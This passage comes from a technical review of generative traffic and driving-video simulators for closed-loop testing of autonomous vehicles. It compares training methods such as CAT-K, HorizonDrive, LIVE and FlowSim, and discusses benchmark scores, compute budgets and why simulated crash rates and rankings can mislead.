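|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.68% | 0.53% | 1.36 |
| More ordinary training | 5.99% | 0.58% | 1.35 |
| Most probable candidate (K = 1) | 4.33% | 1.38% | 1.18 |
| CAT-K, K = 3 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 1.31 |
| CAT-K, K = 8 | 7.71% | 0.45% | 1.68 |

With K = 1, the car stayed closest to the recording on average but left the road more than twice as often as before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, in which the training pulls every candidate towards the recorded path, including candidates for other manoeuvres. The paper reports a 34% reduction in off-road driving with K = 3. If each of the 880 scenes counts once, about two fewer scenes had off-road driving and about 13 fewer had collisions.

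A diffusion model gives neither a list of options nor their probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues leave such models to future work. One could sample several plans and follow the one closest to the recording, but each plan would take N evaluations. Yadav and colleagues similarly train on two-second stretches of the closest predicted path, but their model outputs all its candidate paths at once.

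### Other ways to choose a target

Some newer methods let the rollout stray further and then filter the results or replace the target. *Lao Siji* (2026) fine-tunes the driving model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It discards everything after a rollout's first infraction and, in one of its two sets of scenes, every state more than 4 metres from the recorded path. For some of the remaining states, a program constructs a path that corrects the car's position on its route. The others have no target path, and training only penalises plans that leave too little clearance. A fixed limit like 4 metres is hard to set well because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the right distance depends on the situation, including the car's speed.

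*OPTED* (2026) lets a driving system roll out freely while a teacher program supplies the targets, much like DAgger with a program as the expert. This raised one driving model's benchmark score from 26.5 to 41.8 and another's from 3.9 to 37.1. It did better than a version of RoaD, which keeps rollouts near the recording and constructs its targets with hand-written rules. These results are for the car under test, which should drive well. Using the same method for surrounding traffic would make it less realistic, because the traffic would copy a program instead of ordinary drivers.

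*Apollo World* (2026) describes a traffic model that rolls out the most probable movement at each step and compares the result with the recorded path. Zhang and colleagues found that rollouts of this kind made their results much less realistic. *Apollo World* keeps the ordinary training loss alongside the rollout loss, which may limit this effect.

Reinforcement learning rewards a rollout for its results, so it needs no target for individual states. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a traffic model this way, rewarding rollouts that match the distribution of real traffic. Zhang and colleagues had argued that realism is hard to define as a reward. A reward based on summary statistics could also teach a model to match those statistics and neglect whatever they leave out.

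### Video models that learn from a teacher

Video simulators have the same problem. In a generated street scene, errors show up as smeared lane markings or cars that change shape, and the simulator generates the next frames from the flawed ones.

Self Forcing, a method from 2025, trains a fast "student" model on its own rollouts without comparing them with a recording frame by frame. Instead, it uses a second, slower diffusion model as the teacher. Noise is mixed into the student's finished clip, and the teacher estimates how the noisy clip should change to become a more probable real video. Another network, fitted to the student's output, estimates how it should change to become more typical of the student. The difference between the two estimates is the correction:

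correction = s_teacher(z) − s_student(z),

where z is the noisy clip and s is the direction of change. A clip of a car going straight on can be as good as a clip of the recorded left turn, so the target problem doesn't arise.

But the teacher can evaluate only clips no longer than those it can generate at once, and the compute its attention layers need grows with the square of the clip's length. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) add in *LIVE* that the student may produce less varied video than the teacher, and that nothing limits its errors in rollouts longer than those used in training. Successors such as Self-Forcing++ and LongLive are designed for longer videos.

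*HorizonDrive* (2026), a driving video simulator, addresses the teacher's limited reach by training the teacher to handle errors in its own rollouts. The base model generates long sequences from recorded starts, then learns to predict the recorded next frames from its own degraded ones. Training begins with sequences of about ten chunks, which are the most degraded, and moves to shorter ones with subtler errors. It also gradually blends the generated past into the recorded future to smooth the jump between them.

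This again uses the recording as the target, but the recording is less likely to be wrong here than in a traffic model, because *HorizonDrive* gives the network the map, the positions of the other road users and the car's own movement for the frames it has to generate. These inputs already determine whether a car turns left, so the network mostly has to correct errors in appearance.

The repaired teacher then generates 40 frames at a time, for as long as necessary, and the student learns from it over 20 chunks of 10 frames. The comparison used the nuScenes driving dataset, and the developers retrained the competing methods on the same base model and data. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the single-image equivalent of Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). Lower scores are better on all the measures.

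| | FID | FVD | Average error in heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 41.53 | 161.00 | 3.47° |
| Self-Forcing++ | 28.84 | 147.57 | 3.78° |
| LongLive | 29.05 | 161.41 | 3.28° |
| *HorizonDrive* | 13.82 | 92.99 | 2.60° |

Over 19 successive chunks, *HorizonDrive*'s image quality stayed stable, while that of Self-Forcing++ got steadily worse.

Recovery training for the teacher accounts for only part of the improvement over Self-Forcing++. Without recovery training for either teacher or student, *HorizonDrive* had an FID of 19.24 and an FVD of 141.88. Other parts of the method account for almost two-thirds of the improvement in FID, while nearly all the improvement in FVD came with recovery training. Applying it only to the teacher gave an FID of 14.44 and an FVD of 107.54, compared with 20.34 and 128.77 when it was applied only to the student, so the teacher's recovery training matters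 much more.

The base model was trained on 96 Nvidia 5090 graphics cards. The recovery training took another 10,000 steps on 64 cards, and teaching the student took 200 steps on 32. The recovery training uses stored rollouts refreshed only every 2,000 steps, so the model is partly trained on mistakes it no longer makes. The measured rollouts last about 20 seconds, the length of a nuScenes clip. The developers show minute-long videos but give no scores for them. The student receives new controls only once per chunk, so at 10 frames a second it can take a full second to show the car's response to a driving decision.

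### Keeping the recorded frame, or returning to the start

Building a teacher takes considerable resources, and two methods from 2026 do without one. *AR Forcing* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict what a mobile robot's camera will see. At each training step, the model estimates the next frame and adds that estimate to its history before estimating the following one. The target is always the recorded frame. To save time, the model uses a rough estimate from a single run of the network instead of a full sample. Training is still 7.67 times slower, because the steps have to run in sequence.

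Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on four datasets, using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better).

| | 1 s, ordinary | 1 s, AR Forcing | 16 s, ordinary | 16 s, AR Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 0.330 | 0.261 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TartanDrive | 0.398 | 0.334 | 0.589 | 0.558 |
| SCAND | 0.461 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.582 |
| HuRoN | 0.346 | 0.270 | 0.514 | 0.560 |

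The method helped on every dataset after one second, but after 16 seconds it had almost no advantage on SCAND and did worse than ordinary training on HuRoN. The target problem could explain this pattern. The model receives the robot's recorded movements, which determine where the camera goes, so in an empty landscape the recorded frame remains the right answer. SCAND and HuRoN contain people, who could have walked differently from how they did in the recording. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

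Better images didn't always lead to better plans, either. When a planner used the model to choose a path on RECON, the average path error over 8 seconds fell from 8.83 to 5.80. Over 16 seconds, it was 27.27 with either kind of training.

LIVE changes the target instead. The model starts from a few recorded frames and generates the rest of a 32-frame window. The training program then reverses the order of the generated frames and the camera movements, and the model has to recreate the recorded frames it started from. Those frames are a valid target even if the generated ones have drifted, because the camera did start there. The program adds random noise to the generated frames because otherwise the model could copy the one closest to the start, which is the least damaged. The share of generated frames in the window grows during training.

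On videos of house interiors, LIVE's FID stayed at about 10 for rollouts of 32, 64, 128 and 200 frames, while the other methods got much worse beyond 64. The extra training added 20,000 steps to the 200,000 ordinary ones and used 32 Nvidia H100 graphics cards. When Huang and colleagues removed the return to the start, agreement with the recording over 200 frames fell from 14.57 to 11.18 decibels (peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better), below the 12.21 that the same network reached when trained with Diffusion Forcing.

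FID measures how real the images look, so a stable FID doesn't show that they keep matching the recording. LIVE's agreement with the recording was 18.11 decibels over the first 64 frames, and it also declined as the rollout got longer. Huang and colleagues describe the error as bounded, but their training only encourages a bound and they don't prove one.

LIVE also needs the reverse rollout to make sense. This works for a camera backing out of a room, which sees the same furniture again. But reversed traffic moves in ways that real traffic never does, and once a car has merged into a queue, there is little evidence of which lane it came from. LIVE may therefore suit a simulator of camera images better than a model that decides how cars move.

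### Predicting from a recorded state

With all these methods, the model still builds on its own output. Re-anchoring avoids this by starting each prediction from a recorded state. To predict two seconds ahead, the model makes one two-second jump from the recording instead of four half-second steps that build on its own output.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro et al., 2026) tests both options in a simulator for driving systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Such a system first converts the images into an internal representation, a large block of numbers, and plans from that. FlowSim predicts this representation without generating images, using an earlier representation, the map, the positions of other road users at the target time and how far the car has moved. Wu and colleagues train it on pairs of recorded moments with different gaps between them to prepare it for jumps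 of different lengths.

They feed the predicted representation to the driving system and compare the resulting plan with the one it makes from the real images. The figures are the average distance between the two plans for TransFuser, which plans four seconds ahead. This distance measures how much the simulator changes the system's decisions, not how far a simulated car has drifted.

| Time ahead | Recursive prediction (m) | Direct prediction from the recording (m) |
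|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 1 s | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 s | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2 s | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Recursive prediction was better for the first half-second, the two were about equal at one second, and direct prediction was better after that. With UniAD, a different driving system, the recursive error rose from 0.48 metres at half a second to 0.77 at four seconds, while the direct error rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

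At half a second, both methods start from the same recorded state, so the difference must come from training. The direct model uses one network for both short and long jumps, which probably makes it less accurate on the shortest ones. A simulator could use a model trained on short steps for the first second and the direct model after that, though Wu and colleagues don't test this.

The direct error grows so slowly partly because FlowSim doesn't have to predict where anyone goes. In these tests, the positions at the target time came from the recording. In a real closed-loop run, another program has to supply them, and if that program is a generative traffic model, its errors build up as before. Re-anchoring removes the drift from the driving system's view of the scene but not from the scene itself. FlowSim also has to be trained separately for each driving system. It runs quickly, at 0.04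 to 0.06 seconds per step.

The recorded anchor also becomes less useful as the simulated car departs from the recording. Suppose the recorded car stopped at a red light for ten seconds and the simulated car drives on at 10 metres a second. After four seconds, the simulated car is 40 metres ahead of the recorded car, which is still waiting. The recorded frame from that moment shows the junction from the wrong side, with parked vans hiding what the simulated car should now see. A later frame, from when the recorded car crossed the junction, has the right viewpoint but shows the other cars in the wrong positions, because they have had several more seconds to move. If the simulated car turns into a street that the recorded car never entered, no recorded frame has the right viewpoint.

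Wu and colleagues show one rollout of this kind, lasting 5.5 seconds. They edited a scene so that a car ahead kept driving instead of stopping at a red light, and FlowSim used the recorded frame closest to the simulated car's position as its anchor. The results look plausible, but there is no real recording of the altered scene to compare them with. The measured advantage of re-anchoring therefore applies to a car that stays on its recorded path, while closed-loop tests are meant to show what happens when the car leaves that path.

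## Checking and using a generative simulator

After training a traffic model and choosing a replanning schedule, a developer still has to find out how far to trust the simulated traffic. Most published work relies on one public benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which supplied the settings for the junction example. Its score measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Testing a driving system also requires traffic that responds correctly when the system does something the recorded car didn't.

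### What the challenge scores

For each scene, an entrant simulates 80 steps for up to 128 road users and uploads 32 different rollouts. The challenge uses these rollouts to estimate how probable the recorded future is. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, each scene has only one real future, so nobody can compare the full range of simulated futures with the full range of real ones. If the recorded car stayed on the road and the simulated car left it in 4 of the 32 rollouts, the recorded outcome has an estimated probability of 28/32, or 0.875.

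Since 2025 the score has combined ten statistics instead of nine. Four describe motion, three describe interactions between road users, and three describe how road users keep to the map. The new one records whether a vehicle runs a red light.

Several rules limit what the score covers. The simulation leaves out road users who come into view after the first step, so the challenge never tests a pedestrian who appears from behind a bus. The challenge scores the autonomous vehicle, like every other road user, on how well it imitates the recording. Entrants must keep the vehicle's model separate from the traffic model, but the challenge never replaces it with another driving system. Entrants upload only the finished trajectories, which don't show how the model produced them.

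### The leading models

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The highest score among the 2026 papers considered here is from *AutoWorld* (2026), which also lists the score of RLFTSim, the reinforcement-trained model by Ahmadi and colleagues. The other scores below come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), whose own model is CNeVA.

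| Model | Realism | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | Imitation only, with a self-supervised world model |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | Next-token model, then reinforcement learning |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | Next-token model, imitation |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | 0.7200 | Diffusion |
| CNeVA | 0.7145 | Flow |
| SceneDiffuser, amortised reuse | 0.7030 | Diffusion |

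Next-token models, such as the one Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with CAT-K, choose each movement from a fixed list. Lu and colleagues note that these models dominate the top of the leaderboard. The top four scores are within 0.0013 of each other, while the diffusion and flow models score at least 0.065 lower.

Small differences between published scores mean little, because papers use different versions of the test. The scores for SceneDiffuser and Versatile Behavior Diffusion match those Jiang and colleagues reported under the 2024 rules. Recorded traffic scores 0.819 in that paper and 0.833 in the newer table, a difference ten times the gap between the top four models. Ahmadi and colleagues applied the 2025 weights to older entries and assumed a perfect red-light score for them. *TerraZero* (2026) reports the 2023 version of the metric on almost the whole validation set, but the 2024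 version only on a filtered subset. CNeVA's score also depends on selecting the best of 128 samples, which takes extra computation not reflected in the score.

### The budget for one scene

The 32 rollouts multiply the computation needed for every schedule. The times below assume that each function evaluation takes 18 milliseconds and that all evaluations run one after another.

| Schedule (N = 16) | Evaluations per rollout | Evaluations per scene | Time per scene |
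|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | 16 | 512 | 9 s |
| Amortised reuse | 96 | 3,072 | 55 s |
| Full replanning, k = 10 | 128 | 4,096 | 74 s |
| Full replanning, k = 1 | 1,280 | 40,960 | 12 min |

The CAT-K model makes 16 half-second moves in each rollout, so it needs 512 runs of its network per scene, the same number as one-shot diffusion, yet it can respond to other cars twice a second. The networks differ in size, so equal counts don't mean equal running times, but the counts help explain why next-token models have less need to reuse old plans.

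### What a high score can hide

One-shot generation gave SceneDiffuser its highest realism score even though its cars can't react. A high score also doesn't guarantee a realistic number of collisions. Jiang and colleagues report both:

| | Realism (2024 rules) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SceneDiffuser, one-shot | 0.736 | 0.070 |
| Trajeglish | 0.735 | 0.076 |
| MVTE | 0.732 | 0.090 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion, one-shot | 0.720 | 0.036 |
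| SceneDiffuser, amortised reuse | 0.703 | 0.064 |
| Recorded traffic | 0.819 | 0.028 |

Versatile Behavior Diffusion's collision rate was by far the closest to the recorded rate, but three models that collided about twice as often or more scored higher on realism.

The same conflict appears with other kinds of training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitation model with agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model had a higher realism score than the best self-play agents (0.755 against 0.725), but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks. *Apollo World* reports that reinforcement learning cut its traffic model's collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, while the average distance from the recording over four seconds rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

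Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, point out that the official score mainly covers a selected group of road users in each scene. A car outside that group can drive badly with little effect on the score but still hit the vehicle under test. They therefore also count collisions and traffic violations among all moving road users. When they used hand-written rules to steer the CAT-K model away from bad moves, its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

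### Plotting errors against time

Plotting each error rate against time shows whether a model is slightly wrong throughout or starts well and gets worse, which an average over 80 steps can't show. Lu and colleagues found that the off-road rate of their simulated cars climbed during the rollout and reached 1.3 to 1.9 times the recorded rate by the eighth second. They attribute this to drift, since a constant fault would have shown up from the start.

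The recorded off-road rate was about 17%, so the plot needs a second line for the recorded traffic. Cars in car parks, for example, can count as off-road without any driving error. The tester should plot new collisions at each step rather than the share of cars that have ever collided, which can only rise.

Distance from the recording is less useful here, because it grows even with a perfect model. Suppose half the drivers at the junction turn left and half go straight on, and the two groups are 20 metres apart after two seconds. A simulator that reproduced this split exactly would still be 10 metres from the recording on average. Comparing distributions, such as the range of speeds at each moment, is safer.

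The tester should then repeat the plot at several replanning intervals. If errors grow faster when the model replans more often, feeding the model its own output is probably causing them. It also helps to run the driving system under test at every interval that meets the reaction limit. A crash that happens only at the longest interval may be due to simulated traffic reacting slowly, since a real weakness in the system should show up at the shorter intervals too.

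### Making an outside car depart from the recording

A test of reactivity needs an event that the traffic model didn't plan. The simulation loop that Phoolari and colleagues use allows this because a fixed outside policy drives one car while the diffusion model moves the others. The tester can make that car brake, slow down or drift out of its lane, at several strengths.

*Apollo World* measures the result with a repair rate, which is the share of cases with a collision between the tested car and replayed traffic that become collision-free when the traffic can react. Simulated cars that stopped for everything would also have a high repair rate, so the test set needs to include mild disturbances that real drivers would ignore, such as a car slowing slightly in the next lane.

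Paired runs can measure the reaction time directly. The tester runs a scene twice with the same random noise, but makes the outside car brake after three seconds in only one run. The following car's reaction time is the delay between the braking and the first difference in its speed between the two runs. Repeating the test with different noise shows how much the reaction time varies.

If the software is deterministic, the surrounding traffic should be identical in both runs until the braking starts. If it differs before then, the traffic model has received information about what the outside car is going to do. The test would miss information taken from the recording, because that is the same in both runs. For example, SceneDiffuser received a list of which road users would be visible later.

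*WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a simulator that generates driving video, also evaluates long rollouts by making changes partway through and plotting quality over time. Fifteen experts compared its videos with those of other simulators, and preferred it to *HorizonDrive* in 43 of 60 scenarios, with one tie. These ratings measure how convincing the videos look to people, but a driving system may respond to details that people overlook.

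### Repeating runs

One rollout per scene isn't enough, because another random seed can produce a different outcome. But 32 rollouts of one scene provide less information than one rollout of each of 32 scenes.

Suppose a test has 500 scenes with 32 rollouts each, and the tested car crashes in 1% of the 16,000 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the standard error would be 0.08 percentage points. Now suppose instead that the car crashes in half the rollouts of the most difficult 2% of scenes, and never crashes in the other scenes. The average is still 1%, but the standard error is 0.32 points, four times as large. More rollouts per scene would hardly reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from which scenes happen to be in the test.

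To calculate a confidence interval, the tester should resample whole scenes, with all their rollouts, instead of individual rollouts. If the traffic model or the driving system can be retrained, repeating the test with a version trained from a different seed shows how much the result depends on the seed.

### Replaying recorded driving

Another check is to make the tested car follow its recorded path. The recorded driver did not crash, so a crash in the simulator suggests that something is wrong with the simulator.

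This check works best when all the other vehicles also follow their recordings. If a generative model moves them, a different car may enter a gap that the recorded driver used, and the tested car can't give way because its path is fixed. The crash doesn't prove that the traffic was unrealistic. With generated traffic, the check is most informative in the first second or two, before the scene changes much.

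Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They were adapting published driving models to a new vehicle and tested them in a generative world model, which produces the front-camera view as the car moves. The driving model plans a path from this view, the simulator carries out 0.53 seconds of it, and the driving model replans. The test used 90 four-second events. The original driving model had failed an open-loop test in half of them, and the other half had the same types of scene without such a failure.

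The recorded human path completed all 90 events. In a second check, the driving model received both real images and the simulator's versions of them. Its decision to go or stop was the same for both on 99.0% of frames, and the end points of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres.

The human path didn't depend on the generated images, so the first check mainly tested the map, the recorded positions of other vehicles and the scoring rules. Zhu and colleagues had also used apparent rule violations by the human driver to find and correct errors in that data, so a good result is less surprising. With only 90 events, even a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% in similar events.

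The image comparison is a stronger test of the world model, but even with 99.0% agreement, disagreements can affect a larger share of whole events. The driving model makes about eight plans per event, so if the disagreements were independent, about 8% of events would contain at least one. If they clustered in a few events, the share could be as low as 1%. The median distance also doesn't show how large the worst differences were.

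The comparison used images that had a real counterpart, so it doesn't show how accurate the simulator is once the car leaves the recorded path. The other road users followed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The events lasted only four seconds because longer ones risked distorted images, and the driving model used only the front camera. So these checks support using the simulator for short events in which the car stays near its recorded path and other drivers have no reason to react.

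### Why a simulated crash rate is not a real one

SceneDiffuser's cars collided at a rate of 0.064 with amortised reuse, compared with 0.028 in the recordings. Real drivers crash far less often than even the lower rate, so most of the recorded collisions are probably bounding boxes that overlap because of small errors in the recorded positions and sizes.

Suppose a good driver crashes once in 10,000 hours, or once in 4.5 million eight-second scenes. A simulator with a background crash rate of several per cent can't measure a rate that low, however many scenes the tester runs.

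Simple corrections don't solve this, because they assume that the simulator makes the same errors around the tested car as elsewhere, and that car may create situations that rarely occur in the recordings. The corrections can also disagree. If a driving system has a simulated collision rate of 0.050, scaling it by the ratio of the recorded to the simulated rate might give 0.022, while subtracting the difference between those rates gives 0.014.

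A simulator can produce too many crashes because its cars drift out of their lanes or brake later than real drivers would, or too few because its traffic gives way too readily or it leaves out road users who appear later.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues identify a bias that comes from the recordings. A real driver may have braked for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect. The recording then contains a stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on such recordings learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason. A driving system tested in traffic generated by this model would face too many sudden stops. Changing the replanning interval can't fix this, because the model is correctly imitating incomplete data.

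Wang, Xiang and colleagues use a second network to rate possible moves based on the whole simulated scene, including what the recording car could not have detected. This made bad moves less likely and reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%. However, the researchers chose the rules for labelling moves as good or bad, so the reduction doesn't prove that the remaining collisions occur as often as in real traffic.

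### When a ranking can still hold

A simulator with a biased crash rate may still show which of two driving systems is safer. Let r be a system's true crash rate and b the amount that the simulator adds or removes. The measured difference between systems A and B is

(r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If the simulator adds the same amount to the collision rates of two driving systems, the bias cancels when they are compared, and the ranking is correct however large the bias is. This is most likely for two versions of the same software that drive in a similar style. It is less likely if one brakes hard much more often than the other, because simulated traffic that reacts slowly may hit it from behind each time.

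Suppose that in 1,000 real scenes, cautious system A would hit a cyclist once and system B three times. A brakes hard in 50 of the scenes and B in 10. Real drivers behind them would always stop in time, but some simulated cars don't. The table gives the total number of crashes.

| Hard stops that end in a rear-end crash | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 2% | 2 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
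| 10% | 6 | 4 |

Above 5%, the simulator ranks the more dangerous system as safer. In the slowed-car test by Liu and colleagues, the collision rate ranged from 1.4% to 5.2% depending on the replanning schedule, though that car slowed more gently. The replanning interval can therefore determine which system appears safer.

Traffic that is too accommodating causes the opposite error. If simulated drivers always make room, a system that forces its way into gaps finishes its trips quickly and without penalty.

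One way to handle rear-end crashes is to count only crashes that are the tested system's fault, as Zhu and colleagues do. But this also leaves out rear-end crashes that happen because the system brakes for no reason. It is more informative to list crashes by type and rerun the rear-end ones with faster-reacting traffic. If system A ranks below system B only because of crashes that disappear in the rerun, the simulator caused its lower rank.

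Zhu and colleagues also show that a ranking can change between open-loop and closed-loop tests. They trained the same driving model in several ways. The open-loop score in the table rates each complete four-second plan. The other columns come from the 90 events in the generated world.

| Training | Open-loop score | Success in closed loop | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
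| Imitation of local driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on complete plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning in the generated world | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Or reinforcement learning with recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The model with the best open-loop score had the lowest success rate. On average, the first part of its plans was 0.70 metres a second faster than the car's current speed. The car carried out only this part before replanning, so it sped up again with each new plan. The open-loop score was barely affected by this fault. When Zhu and colleagues sped up the start of recorded human paths by 1 metre a second, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

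In the last version, the car's speed and position follow its decisions during training, but the camera images still come from the recording. Such a rollout takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when the world model generates the images. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether these faster rollouts could replace the generated world for ranking models. They compared the original model with two others trained on complete plans. In events where two models had different outcomes in the generated world, the faster rollouts also ranked the more successful one higher 73% of the time in one comparison and 69% in the other. The open-loop score did so 43% and 49% of the time, no better than chance.

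The two best methods differ by 2.2 percentage points, or about two of the 90 events, which is too little to choose between them. The comparison also relies on results from the generated world, not from the road. We can be more confident in a ranking that holds at several replanning intervals and with a second, independently trained traffic model, although both models could still share errors learned from the same recordings.

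### Simulating whole trips

An eight-second simulation is long enough to test a junction but not a whole trip. Over a minute, the autonomous vehicle leaves behind much of the traffic it started with, so the simulator has to add new road users and traffic lights. SceneDiffuser can't do this because it takes the set of road users as an input. When Tan and colleagues ran it for 60 seconds with a fixed set, traffic tended to come to a standstill because every road user had to stay near the autonomous vehicle.

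For each road user and time step, SceneDiffuser++ adds a number that represents whether the autonomous vehicle can detect that road user. This number changes when a car arrives, disappears behind a lorry or drives away. The same network also generates the positions and colours of traffic lights.

When a car is absent, it has no position for the network to learn, so Tan and colleagues replace its missing values with zeros and, for those steps, train the network only on whether the car is present. During sampling, they multiply each road user's other values by its predicted degree of presence after every denoising step. A car can therefore remain partly present until later denoising steps determine whether it belongs in the scene. Forcing an early yes-or-no decision made the number of road users much less realistic.

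The training clips are only 9.1 seconds long, but the simulator can run for longer by taking its own output as input. Tan and colleagues use full replanning with N = 32 and k = 40, so a 60-second run takes 15 × 32 = 480 evaluations for the traffic. A second copy of the model, which drives the autonomous vehicle, takes another 480. At this replanning interval, amortised reuse would take more evaluations, 632 for each copy.

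No recording of the same minute exists for comparison, and simulated cars no longer correspond to particular recorded ones. Tan and colleagues therefore move a window the length of a recorded clip along the rollout. In each window they collect statistics such as the number of road users, their average speed and the share that collide. They then compare the distribution P of each statistic with its distribution Q in the recordings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

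JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if P and Q are the same and rises as they move apart. The figures below are averages over all the windows in a run with k = 40.

| Length of run | Number of road users | Road users entering | Off-road rate | Collision rate | Red-light and other signal violations |
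|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.253 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.413 | 0.158 |
| 60 s | 0.305 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.419 | 0.163 |
| 120 s | 0.346 | 0.227 | 0.195 | 0.417 | 0.172 |
| 300 s | 0.402 | 0.276 | 0.208 | 0.410 | 0.224 |

Most of the measures get steadily worse in longer runs, which Tan and colleagues attribute to accumulated error. The averages understate the decline because they include the early part of each run. If the early windows are about equally good in all the runs, the divergence in the number of road users must be about 0.44 in the last three minutes of the longest run, compared with 0.25 in the first 30 seconds. The distance at which new road users appear stayed nearly constant, so the model's timing of new traffic seems to get worse more than its placement does.

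The divergence in collision rate, by contrast, was high from the start and didn't grow with the length of the run, so drift is unlikely to be its main cause. Shortening the replanning interval from k = 80 to k = 10 reduced the divergence from 0.448 to 0.312. Tan and colleagues explain that the traffic model can place a new car directly in the path of the autonomous vehicle, because it has no information about where that vehicle will go before the next plan. Replanning at k = 10 reduces this problem but raises the number of evaluations needed for the traffic in a 60-second run to 1,920.

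A simpler simulator can still be better for some purposes. The Intelligent Driver Model is a set of hand-written rules for following other cars. When SceneDiffuser++ drove the autonomous vehicle, traffic controlled by these rules had a collision divergence of 0.299, compared with 0.419 for traffic from SceneDiffuser++. But the rule-based simulator added no new cars, and its divergence for road users entering was 0.626, compared with 0.212 for SceneDiffuser++.

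The measure has two limitations that matter for testing. A divergence doesn't show whether there are too many collisions or too few, so anyone using it for safety work also needs the collision rates. Because each window covers only about nine seconds, a car that keeps circling the same block could look normal in every window. Detecting such faults would require recordings of whole trips.
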